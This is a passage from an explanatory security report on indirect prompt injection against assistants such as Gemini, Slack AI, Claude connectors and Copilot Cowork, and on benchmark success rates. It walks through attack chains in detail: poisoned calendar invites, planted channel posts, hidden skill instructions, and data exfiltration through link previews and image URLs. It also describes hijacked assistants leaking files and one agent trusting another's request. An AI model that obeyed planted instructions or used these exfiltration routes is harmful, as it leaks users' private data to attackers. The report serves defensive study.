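4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions.
5. When one of the other defences stops something, a notification tells the user.

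Nassi and colleagues note that these protections were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their attacks. Google later told them that it had rerun their prompts, along with many variations, and that the defences held, but it published no figures. Google's statement also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of them working on the live product.

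The third layer directly addresses the theft of meeting titles, because that attack needed a web address. Miggo's attack didn't use one, and the first two layers could easily miss its text, which read like an ordinary request. That left the fourth layer, which could help only if Gemini asked before creating the event.

Nassi and colleagues had predicted that a different set of five defences would reduce both the email and the meeting thefts to medium risk. They reasoned that an attacker would then need expert AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. Miggo got past Google's actual defences with plausible English, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because Google may not have adopted all five proposals. One proposed defence would make Gemini ask the user before the same agent makes a second tool call in a single response. That rule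 is meant to catch the sequence in Miggo's attack, where the Calendar agent would have read events and then created one.

### Did Gemini ask before it created the event?

Eliyahu told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack worked "without any direct user interaction", and SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports the same. As with other zero-click attacks, the target still had to ask an ordinary question first, which is why Nassi and colleagues called their own attacks "1/2-click". The claim makes sense if it means the target didn't click a link, open the attacker's event or approve anything.

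Whether the target had to approve anything is where Miggo's account is hard to square with Google's. Google had announced a confirmation step months earlier. If it covered new events, Marit would have seen a request to approve one and could have refused. The public record gives these dates:

- **June 13, 2025.** Google's example of a risky action is deleting a calendar event, which it says "may" trigger a request for confirmation.
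- **June 26, 2025.** Google sends a statement for the researchers' paper. According to Nassi, Cohen and Yair, whose project page reproduces it, Google had introduced confirmations "broadly", for potentially risky operations involving data in Workspace, its suite of office products.
- **January 19, 2026.** News of Miggo's attack appears. In Miggo's account, Gemini created the event and the target never took any action.
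- **March 2026.** Google's help page tells users that they can select Undo in the "confirmation notification" after Gemini creates an event.

A general confirmation system was therefore in force at least six months before Miggo published. None of these statements lists creating an event among the actions that need approval, and the news reports don't say when Miggo ran its test, so there is no known date from which Gemini had to ask before adding an event. If Miggo's description is accurate, Gemini didn't ask during the test. The March help page suggests that even after the fix, Gemini created ordinary events without asking and let the user undo them. Google calls the system "contextual", so Gemini may still have asked in riskier situations.

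Google may have considered new events harmless because the user can easily remove an unwanted one, whereas deleting an event can make someone miss a meeting. For data theft, creating an event is more dangerous than deleting one, because a new event can hold a full summary of the day, while a deleted event gives the attacker nothing to read. Clicking Undo doesn't help if the attacker has already read the new event. Google Calendar also lets anyone who can see all event details subscribe to email alerts for new events, so the attacker could learn about the event as soon as Gemini created it.

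Asking for approval before creating the event would be better, though people may click through without reading. The request would have to show the event's description as well as its title and time. If it showed only "Free time, Saturday", Marit might well approve it, and the summary of the supplier meeting would be on the calendar.

### Google's defences in 2026

Google has not said what it changed in response to Miggo. Its fullest later account of its defences is *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), published on April 2, 2026. Gavish writes for Google's security team that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The post lists three defences that a central policy engine controls using fixed rules outside the model: user confirmation, the cleaning of web addresses, and limits on which tools Gemini may use one after another.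 Google can change these rules quickly, without retraining a model.

The limits on sequences of tools are the most relevant to calendar theft. A rule could require approval whenever Gemini tries to write an event after reading an invitation from someone else, regardless of the invitation's content. Gavish doesn't list the actual rules, so outsiders can't tell whether Google has one like this. A strict version would annoy users, who often ask Gemini to look at their calendar and then add something to it.

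The other defences still depend on recognising attacks. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, and generates variations of them. It uses these to retrain its classifiers and to make Gemini itself more resistant. It then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with each defence switched on and off, which is a sensible way to test. Gavish reports that fewer attacks now succeed but doesn't give a rate.

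New attacks kept appearing while Google added these layers. In August 2025 SafeBreach reported one that used notifications from apps like WhatsApp and Slack, and Google stopped it that November by improving its classifiers, as SecurityWeek reported when the details came out in June 2026. As of May 2026, Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* says that Gemini may warn users about suspicious content, leave it out of an answer, or decline to answer. A Google help page for Workspace said much the same in July. Neither page mentions approval for new calendar events. A company that doesn't want to rely on Google's filters can limit colleagues to free/busy access, which would hide the descriptions of events with default visibility, even those Gemini wrote.

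## How do assistants in Slack and Teams leak private conversations?

A company can hide calendar details, but hiding messages would defeat the purpose of Slack and Microsoft Teams. Most messages are in channels, each with its own members, and an assistant may read several channels to answer one question. Anyone who can post in one of those channels can therefore try to influence what the assistant does with messages from the others.

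### Slack AI in August 2024

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an early case. PromptArmor tested Slack AI, a feature that answers questions about a workspace's messages. Slack AI searched the user's private channels and the workspace's public channels, including ones the user had never joined.

The secret in the test was an API key, a password that one program uses to log in to another.

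1. A developer saved the key in a private channel that had no other members.
2. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there.
3. The developer asked Slack AI for the key. Slack AI retrieved both messages and passed them to the model together.
4. The model followed the attacker's instruction. The developer saw what looked like an error message, with a link for logging in again. The link led to the attacker's site, and its address contained the key.
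5. The developer clicked the link, and the attacker's server recorded the address.

The attacker could never read the private channel. The planted post named the service the key belonged to, but PromptArmor thought a vaguer instruction might work as well.

The developer would also have had trouble working out what had happened. Slack AI cites sources for its answers, but this answer cited only the developer's own private channel, and the attacker's post didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, where the attacker only wanted to show the user a phishing link, the answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations depended partly on chance.

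PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on August 14. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because any member can search public channels and this was "intended behavior". The reply didn't address PromptArmor's complaint that an instruction in a public post could cause a key from a private channel to leave the company. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack didn't yet understand the nature and severity of the problem.

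PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account could "phish users for certain data" under very limited circumstances, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The circumstances were limited, since the attack needed both an account and a click. But Slack had extended Slack AI to uploaded files on August 14. PromptArmor warned that an employee could now upload a PDF with hidden instructions, so the attacker would no longer need an account. This was a prediction, because PromptArmor had finished testing before the change.

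Slack didn't explain how the patch works. It may have changed how Slack AI handles links, or only blocked instructions like the one PromptArmor reported. Slack AI showed its answer to the person who had asked, and the key wasn't sent until that person clicked the link. The bigger change since 2024 is that many newer assistants post messages, and messaging apps often open the links in messages automatically, so data can leak without a click.

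### Link previews remove the click

When a link appears in a message, the app usually fetches the page to show a link preview, such as a title or a picture. Slack calls this unfurling. The website receives the full address, including any private data in it, just as it would if someone clicked the link.

*The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows that Slack itself contacts the linked site when it unfurls a link. By default, Slack unfurls every link that a user or an app posts. When Rehberger posted one, the website's log showed a visit from Slackbot-LinkExpanding, a Slack program. Neither the user's computer nor the program running the assistant contacted the site, so a company that blocks suspicious sites on its own network would have no request to block.

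An assistant can leak data even if it can post only in a private channel. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* (2025) shows this with a Slack connector that Anthropic once published as an example for other developers. A company could configure the connector to post in a single private channel, and might then let an assistant post there without asking, since only the team can read the channel. In one demonstration, a user asked Anthropic's Claude to summarise a document and post the summary for colleagues. Instructions in the document made Claude read the latest message in another channel, put it into a web address, and post the link in the team's private channel. When Slack fetched the page, it sent the message to the attacker's server.

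In a second demonstration, the attacker hid instructions in a source code file, using characters that people can't see but the model can read. Claude Code took an API key from the programmer's settings file and posted it in a link in the same way. If the link pointed to an image, three different Slack programs requested the image, so the attacker received the data several times.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on May 27, 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the connector, though it's unclear whether the report was the reason. Anthropic didn't patch the flaw. People were still downloading the connector more than 14,000 times a week when the advisory appeared, although that figure can include repeat downloads by the same company.

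VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-34072, with every default installation affected and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Rehberger estimated 7.5. VulnCheck assumed that an attacker could also alter and disrupt other systems, but neither demonstration did that.

### The preview tests of February 2026

PromptArmor later set up a website to find out how many assistants have this problem. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how people could use the site to test their own combination of assistant and messaging app. If the app fetched a preview of the site, the visitor could see the request and any data in it. The site also counted the requests made by each program, such as Slackbot or Telegram's equivalent. Visitors could then report which assistant was responsible, or report a combination that hadn't produced a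 preview.

PromptArmor showed that OpenClaw, an agent that many people talk to through messaging apps, was vulnerable with its default Telegram settings. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord, and Teams with Copilot Studio as affected.

The results for most combinations came from members of the public who visited PromptArmor's test site. A server log proves that a program fetched the address, but PromptArmor relied on visitors to identify the assistant, and they may have changed its settings. The visitors also chose to run a security test, so their reports can't show what share of companies is exposed. The site tested whether the app would open a link from the assistant, but not how often a hidden instruction could get the assistant to write one.

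Turning previews off is simple for whoever runs the assistant:

- **Slack.** The program that posts the message can set two options, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, to false. Rehberger added both to Anthropic's connector, and the previews stopped.
- **OpenClaw on Telegram.** The owner can set `linkPreview` to false in the Telegram part of OpenClaw's configuration file.

The person reading the messages may be unable to change either setting. Embrace The Red recommends that developers turn link previews off by default in any AI tool that posts messages, perhaps with a list of approved sites for companies that want some previews. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to let companies control previews for each channel, so that they could turn them off only where an assistant posts.

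Without a preview, the attacker again needs someone to click the link. That is an improvement, but the link is still in the message, and an attacker can give people a reason to click it, as with the fake error in Slack AI.

### How Copilot Cowork leaked files in a message to its own user

In May 2026 PromptArmor published a more serious attack, on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Cowork is an agent that works across Microsoft 365 with its user's permissions. It can search the user's files, send email and post in Teams.

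PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* begins with a skill, a text file that teaches Cowork how to do a particular job. Users can write their own skills or download them from the internet, and Cowork loads them from a folder in the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. The attack then went as follows:

1. The user uploaded a skill file of 81 lines, five of which contained the attacker's instructions.
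2. The user asked Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork loaded the skill.
3. Cowork found the user's recent documents and requested a download link for each. These links were pre-authenticated, meaning that anyone who had one could download the file without logging in.
4. Cowork sent the user a Teams message with the review. The message also called for images from the attacker's website, and the image addresses contained the download links.
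5. The user opened the message. This triggered requests for the images, which gave the attacker the links and with them the files. They included financial records and personal data.

Cowork should have stopped at the fourth step to ask permission, because Microsoft told users at the time that it would do so before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

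Cowork decided whether to ask for approval by looking at a message's recipient, so it didn't ask before sending a message to its own user. This spared users annoying requests to approve notes to themselves, which seem harmless, but images in the message sent data elsewhere. Microsoft 365 Copilot had already leaked data through images.

At least one customer had come across the exemption a month earlier. In *Cowork can't send emails?*, a post on Microsoft's forum, VirginiaH1 (2026) complained that Cowork couldn't email other people because the approval request never appeared. Test emails to the user's own address went through. Cowork's explanation was that these "appear to be auto-approved". An assistant's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one agrees with what PromptArmor later found. The problem with emailing other people disappeared within two days.

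The user was also unlikely to notice the theft in Cowork. Cowork included the Teams message in its list of completed steps, but clicking on that step didn't show what the message contained.

### Five successes in five trials

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The wording of the user's request didn't matter as long as Cowork loaded the skill. PromptArmor first used the automatic setting, which switched between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then selected Opus 4.7, and the same instructions worked. Opus 4.7 leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly and included every document from that week's Cowork sessions.

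Five trials are too few to measure the success rate precisely. An attack with a 60% success rate would still succeed in all five trials about 8% of the time. PromptArmor also doesn't say how many of the five used each model.

The use of a skill file matters more, because Cowork is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, and the attacker's five lines were among them. PromptArmor correctly points out that instructions could also arrive through web pages or connectors, but a model might be less likely to follow them there. The result is therefore strong evidence about attacks through downloaded skills, but weaker evidence about attacks through an email from a stranger.

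The exemption applies wherever the instructions come from. Once Cowork had accepted them, it could send the Teams message without a person's approval.

### Scheduled tasks

People tend to automate jobs like a weekly review, and Cowork lets them. Nobody is watching when a scheduled task runs, so nobody can stop it if it does something odd. The task also repeats, so one poisoned skill could leak new documents every week. The files still leak only when the user opens the message, but most people will open a review they asked for.

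Cowork's automation has grown since PromptArmor's test. It allowed five scheduled prompts in April and 25 by November, according to *Copilot Cowork Governance* (2026) by Ragnar Heil, who writes about Microsoft 365. Heil adds that an incoming email or Teams message can now start a task too. An outsider might therefore be able to choose when Cowork runs, as with Microsoft's finance agent. These tasks ask before they change a shared system, unless the user approved the action in advance. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) confirms that Cowork may collect approvals while a user sets up a recurring task, so that the task can later run unattended.

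### What administrators can do

PromptArmor mainly suggests reducing what users, and therefore Cowork, can open. Administrators can also block downloads from particular SharePoint sites, or of files with a particular sensitivity label, so that Cowork can't obtain the download links. But people can then view those files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) notes that Copilot can still use the contents of a file in its answers when downloads of that file are blocked. A hijacked Cowork could presumably put a short passage from the file into an image address, although it couldn't hand over the file itself.

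The same guide tells companies to forbid staff from choosing "Don't ask again" when Cowork requests approval to send something. That is sensible for messages to other people, but it has no effect on messages to the user themselves, which Cowork sent without requesting approval.

### Has Microsoft removed the exemption?

Microsoft doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the exemption. PromptArmor presented it as a risk in Cowork's design rather than a specific bug, and its article mentions neither a reply nor a fix. Willison (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on May 26 that Cowork "was allowing" these emails. The past tense could suggest that the problem was over, but Willison doesn't mention a fix either.

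Microsoft did fix a different flaw. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026) describes how code in a skill could contact an attacker's server from the sandbox, the closed environment where Cowork runs programs. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, and Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had fixed it. The attack used a service that copies files in and out of the sandbox, so we can't infer anything about Teams messages from the fix.

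Microsoft's descriptions of the approval rule have varied. In June, its *Application card* called approval Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" and applied it to sending emails and posting messages. The August support page asks for approval of "actions involving other people", which would leave room for an exemption. By September, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) told users, "You approve each action before it happens", which, read literally, allows no exemption. But Microsoft had also promised approval in April, when the exemption existed, so the September sentence isn't good evidence that anything changed.

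A new test would settle the matter, but none seems to be public. A company that uses Cowork can run a simple one by asking it to send the user a harmless email and Teams message, then checking whether it asks for approval first. If it doesn't, the company may not be able to fix this, because in November Heil found no documented setting that lets an administrator force approvals.

### Channels that outsiders can read

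An attacker who can read a channel doesn't need a link. Slack and Teams both let companies invite guests or share a channel with a partner company. Suppose Halden Pumps shares a channel with one of its suppliers, and someone at the supplier posts a question with an instruction hidden in it. Marit Solberg asks the assistant to answer the open questions. It looks up the prices that Halden pays other suppliers and includes them in its reply, and the supplier reads them in the channel. Turning off link previews wouldn't prevent this, and the destination wouldn't look unusual because the assistant regularly posts there.

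This attack is plausible, but the public evidence on chat assistants mostly involves links and previews rather than posts that an attacker, guest or partner read. PromptArmor warns in its guide that messages from guests and outside chats can reach Cowork, and that Cowork posts back into channels, where the text remains. Its examples are the Slack AI attack and a leak through link previews. Neither involved a guest reading private data that an assistant had posted.

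Rehberger's first demonstration with the Slack connector comes close. Claude posted a link in a private channel, and the link contained the latest message from a different channel. Members of the private channel could read that message in the link, even if Slack had never fetched the page. Rehberger was interested in the link preview and didn't examine who belonged to each channel, but the demonstration still shows that a hidden instruction can make an assistant copy text from one channel into another.

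An attacker who can change a user's stored files can make an assistant leak data that the attacker can't read directly. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a demonstration of this by the security company Altered Security at the AltSecCON conference. The attacker tricked a fictional finance chief into giving access to a Microsoft account, which let the attacker read and change its OneDrive files. The attacker couldn't read the finance chief's private Gmail account, but the AI assistant Cowork could, because it used a skill to summarise newsletters there every day. The attacker replaced that skill with one that also collected personal information. The next time the skill ran, Cowork saved a home address, a credit card number and temporary login details in a OneDrive folder, where the attacker read them.

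Cowork's reasoning treated this as acceptable because the file stayed in the user's own OneDrive and Cowork hadn't shared it. Gemini's calendar attack worked in much the same way. Altered Security's version took far more work because the attacker first had to break into the account. The speaker also said that the poisoned skill took a lot of trial and error and that the attack worked for only about two months.

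Researchers may have published so little about guests and shared channels because leaks through links are easier to demonstrate. A link can carry data to an attacker who has no access to the company's chat, and the researcher can clearly prove the leak from the server log. A guest needs an invitation, and employees in the channel might notice the post. These obstacles wouldn't deter a dishonest supplier who is already a member and needs only one useful answer.

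Assistants can also write to more places than before. In November 2026 Microsoft made a feature generally available that lets Copilot and Cowork create and change content in connected apps, including Jira and Notion, which companies sometimes share with partners. According to Heil, users must approve such changes by default, and they see the tool, the connector and the details that Copilot will send. Heil mentions no warning about who else can read the page or ticket. Users can also choose "Always allow" for a tool, and Heil found no documented way for an administrator to disable that option. Heil therefore considers the user's permissions in the connected app the most important control, since Cowork can write only where the user can.

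## How often do these attacks succeed in controlled tests?

PromptArmor's attack on Cowork worked in all five trials, while all 720 attempts against Claude Code failed. These results are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Such rates depend on the product, the choice of attacks and how often the testers let the attacker try again. The largest public test on email is a contest that Microsoft ran in 2024 and 2025, and its records are detailed enough to show where attacks fail.

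### Microsoft's email contest

Contestants attacked a simulated mail assistant by sending it a single email. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, explain that a simulated user made a fixed request, the program fetched some emails, and the model answered. The model also had a tool for sending email, which the user had not asked it to use. To win, a contestant had to make the model call that tool with a particular recipient and a particular text. There were four levels:

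| Level | The user's request | Emails fetched | What the model had to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Summarise the latest emails | Two, always including the attacker's | A fixed word |
| **2** | Summarise the latest emails | Ten, always including the attacker's | A fixed word |
| **3** | A question about a named project | The ten most relevant | A fixed word |
| **4** | A question about a quarterly budget | The ten most relevant | A profit forecast from another email |

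Only Level 4 involved stealing data. At each level, contestants could choose among several defences:

- **Spotlighting** puts tags around the emails, replaces the spaces between words with a random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.
- **Prompt Shield**, a Microsoft classifier, scans the text for injections.
- **TaskTracker** compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, looking for signs that its task has changed.
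- **An LLM judge**, a second language model, reads the emails and decides whether they contain an injection.
- **The full stack** combines all four.

The models, both now old, were Phi-3-medium, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Contestants knew how the defences worked but not the exact name of the email tool, and they couldn't see the model's answer. After each attempt, though, the website showed them which stages their email had passed, and a real attacker rarely gets such good feedback.

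The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. A second phase that spring, with stronger defences, brought the totals to 839 participants and 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct.

### Where the attacks failed

In the first phase, the program fetched the attacker's email about 362,000 times. Roughly half of those emails got past the detectors:

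| Stage reached | Not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| **The program fetched the email** | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| **The model called the email tool** | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| **The recipient was right** | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| **The text was right too** | 3,000 | 21,400 |

An attack counted as a success only if the email escaped detection and made the model send exactly the right message. Of all submissions, 3,000 (0.8%) met both conditions. Without detectors, about 24,400 (6.6%) would have succeeded.

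In one contest, detected emails triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for undetected ones. Instructions blunt enough to make the model use the tool were usually also easy to detect. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) counted distinct texts from this contest and a similar one, and found that about 2% achieved the attacker's goal.

These low rates are for single submissions, most of which were experiments, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also report the share of teams that eventually solved a puzzle they attempted. On Level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams got past the text classifier, 53% past spotlighting, 44% past TaskTracker and 32% past the judge. About 17% got past all the defenses combined, though that figure could be based on very few teams.

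Across the four levels, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. A program can easily write 500 emails, which would be tedious to do by hand.

Combining the defences also causes false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the full set of detectors on 1,000 real emails from Enron, the failed energy company whose staff mail became public, and 10% were flagged as attacks. They accept that this is too many for a working product. At that rate, Marit Solberg's assistant would have held back about one of that morning's nine messages.

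### What contestants learned by adapting

Phi-3 often followed direct instructions. GPT-4o-mini was harder to hijack, and contestants had more success against it with text that seemed to continue the user's task, such as an invented conversation about the email. The top teams also inserted the special markers that separate one speaker's turn from another's, so that the model would treat part of the email as a new request from the user. Ye and colleagues measured this same confusion about roles.

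Some teams used the subject line to make their email rank higher in the search, while others put the instruction there and left the body looking like ordinary mail. GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when it read only two emails, so an assistant that reads many emails at once may be easier to hijack than one that reads a single message.

For the second phase, Microsoft removed the special markers from incoming text, blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, and updated the detectors. No team then got past the full stack of defences on GPT-4o-mini. That is a good result for layered defences, but the second phase used only Levels 1 and 2, so nobody tried to steal data from another email. Microsoft also made these changes all at once, so it is impossible to tell which one helped most.

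The attackers had improved as well. The newer version of the text classifier caught 68% of the first phase's working attacks but only 49% of the second phase's. The judge's detection rate fell much less, from 99.4% to 96.5%. Ordinary business email is full of requests, and a classifier that looks only at the text has trouble distinguishing requests meant for the reader from requests meant for the assistant.

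### AgentDojo and usefulness under attack

Most researchers use a ready-made test instead of running a contest. For assistants with tools, the usual one is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a Slack workspace, a bank, a travel agency, and an office with mail, calendar and file tools. Each of its 629 test cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text in something the assistant will read while doing the task. Because everyone can run the same cases, researchers can compare models and defences directly.

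AgentDojo also measures usefulness under attack, the share of cases in which the assistant completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. An assistant that refused to read mail would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. In Microsoft's contest, almost no attacks on Phi-3 worked when spotlighting was on and there were many emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the altered formatting had left the model unable to read the emails properly.

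AgentDojo's weakness is that its attacks are fixed templates. Developers can make a model resist those templates without making it resist an attacker who writes something new. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the contest on models that contestants had never attacked, and the rates were much higher than on AgentDojo:

| Model | AgentDojo | Contest emails |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 20% | 58% |
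| **Meta SecAlign**, trained to resist injection | Under 5% | 32% |
| **GPT-5**, high reasoning | At most 0.2% | 22.8% |

The replay counted any unauthorised use of the email tool as a success, so these rates aren't comparable with the contest's 0.8%. But they show that a near-perfect score on AgentDojo is little evidence of resistance to attack emails written by people. Damianakis and Psounis reach a similar conclusion from the text of the emails, finding that contestants favoured methods that are too rare in common benchmarks.

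AgentDojo's attacks almost never worked on GPT-5, so the benchmark is of little use for measuring the models of 2026. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested newer models by having GPT-5.4 write 500 new attack emails based on methods that had worked in the contest. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 on GPT-5.2 (2%). Nobody revised the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

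### The assistant has to fetch the poisoned email

Many demonstrations give the poisoned email directly to the model. In a large mailbox, an assistant often has to search for relevant emails first. A common method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search then returns the few emails whose numbers are closest to those of the question. If it returns five and the attacker's email ranks sixth, the attack fails because the model never reads that email.

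Microsoft's contest hardly tested whether the program would fetch the attacker's email. Two levels always included that email, and on the other levels contestants knew the topic of the question, so the program fetched about 98% of submissions.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, ran tests on 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each question, they added one malicious text and checked whether it appeared in the top five search results. It never did without preparation. The researchers then added a prefix to the text, typically ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A program found the prefix by generating thousands of candidates, keeping those that brought the text closest to the expected question, and repeating. This required only ordinary paid access to the embedding model and cost as little as $0.21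 per question.

With the prefix, the malicious text reached the top five almost every time on most collections. It reached the top five less often on collections where many genuine documents closely matched the question, but about 15 tokens were still typically enough to get it there more than 80% of the time.

Chang and colleagues also ran the whole attack on an Enron employee's mailbox. They generated ten questions about subjects that came up often in the mail, and planted one malicious email for each. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the email began with both the prefix and the expected question:

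| What the email made the assistant do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Send a phishing link to all contacts** | 98% | 84% |
| **Run a program that steals login keys**, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| **Run the same program**, several agents working together | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost always refused to run the program when it worked alone. In the group, one agent read the mail and another ran code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second agent trusted the first agent's request because it never saw the email or the user's question. Neither attack quite matches the thefts in the previous sections, since a program sent out the login keys and the mass email contained a link instead of private data. Still, the assistant nearly always emailed people the user had never mentioned.

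The paper's results suggest that the special prefix matters less for mail than for large document collections. In most of the mail tests, copying the user's expected question into the email put that email in the top five every time. Guessing the question is harder, although some questions, such as how to claim travel expenses, are easy to guess.

The prefix also has to suit the embedding model. A prefix made for a small open model reached the top five results on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Chang and colleagues didn't test searches that combine embeddings with keywords or re-rank the results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

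Some assistants have no such barrier because they read all of the day's mail, as Marit's does, or every message that arrives, as Zenity's agent does. Tests that assume the model reads the attacker's email are realistic for these assistants.

### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, gives an average resistance to indirect injections of 99.79%, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has dropped an older test called "Connectors" because recent models resist nearly all of its attacks.

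These figures are impressive, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. A model may do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against an unfamiliar one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also notes that such percentages don't measure the probability of a real breach.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran an outside test with 1,810 attacks from its public contests. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, and some aimed to steal data. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded at least once against Astra in 8.5% of cases on average, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Astra did better than Sol on both tests, but the attack success rate against it after 15 attempts was about 40 times the single-attempt rate that OpenAI measured in its own test.

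Assistants can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, where instructions were ambiguous and permissions complicated. Astra disclosed data it shouldn't have in 4.3% of the relevant tests, and in 4.5% when it had a policy telling it when to ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, Sol's rate fell from 14.1% to 8.8%.

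In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), citing the same system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a demanding test because adaptive attackers change their attacks in response to earlier failures, but results from coding tasks may not carry over to email.

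Those figures are already a little old. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade on November 9. Google's April account of Gemini's defences gave no success rate to compare with those figures.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) discusses Anthropic's February results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a desktop computer. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time, but after 200 attempts the attacker had succeeded at least once in nearly 80% of cases.

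### How a small rate adds up

Suppose an attacker emails 100 people at Halden Pumps, and each person's assistant reads the message. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With OpenAI's single-attempt rates, this gives:

| Attempts | *p* = 0.21% (Astra) | *p* = 3.77% (Sol) |
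|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| **15** | 3.1% | 44% |
| **100** | 19% | 98% |
| **1,000** | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Even with Astra's low rate, the attacker would have about a one-in-five chance of getting data from someone at Halden. One leak may be enough, since many employees can open the same price list.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. This is rarely true of real attacks. If Halden's staff all use the same assistant, an email that fails against one employee will probably fail against most of the others. Halden's security team might also notice the first few emails and block the rest. But an attacker who learns from each failure can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

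The formula can be far off, as it was for Opus 4.6. At 18% per attempt, independent attempts would reach 80% after eight tries, but the measured success rate was still just under 80% after 200. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, and repeating an attack on a hard one gains little.

Microsoft's contest produced similar evidence. Some teams got past the text classifier quickly, while a few needed a very large number of attempts. The average number of submissions needed before a first success was 89, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about equal to the average.

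It's also risky to use a success rate from one test to forecast the results of another. Using OpenAI's own rates, the formula predicts 3.1% for Astra and 44% for Sol after 15 attempts. Gray Swan measured 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, so the prediction was too low for Astra and too high for Sol. The two tests used different attacks, and a company's real attackers will use others.

### Why five out of five can fit with a rate of 2%

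PromptArmor ran one attack on one product five times, so its result measures how reliably that attack works once somebody has found it. A benchmark average instead covers many attacks, most of which fail, across many tasks.

If two of the 100 attacks in a benchmark always work and the other 98 never do, the average success rate is 2%. But an attacker who finds one of the two will succeed every time until somebody fixes the flaw. Researchers who publish demonstrations have usually already searched for attacks that work, which is why their success rates are high.

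A company choosing between two models can reasonably compare their benchmark averages if both models faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts. To judge whether its own mail assistant is safe, the company needs to know whether anyone can find an attack that works reliably on that assistant, with its particular tools and settings. The best way to find out is to have skilled testers attack it repeatedly, adapting as they go, and count how many eventually get data out.

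## Have criminals used assistants to send out stolen data?

Contests and benchmarks measure what an attacker could do to an assistant, but not whether criminals are doing it. Criminals have put hidden instructions for AI assistants into real emails, and some sell tools for writing such instructions. But in the best-documented theft of mail sent by assistants, a malicious connector stole the mail while the assistants worked normally.

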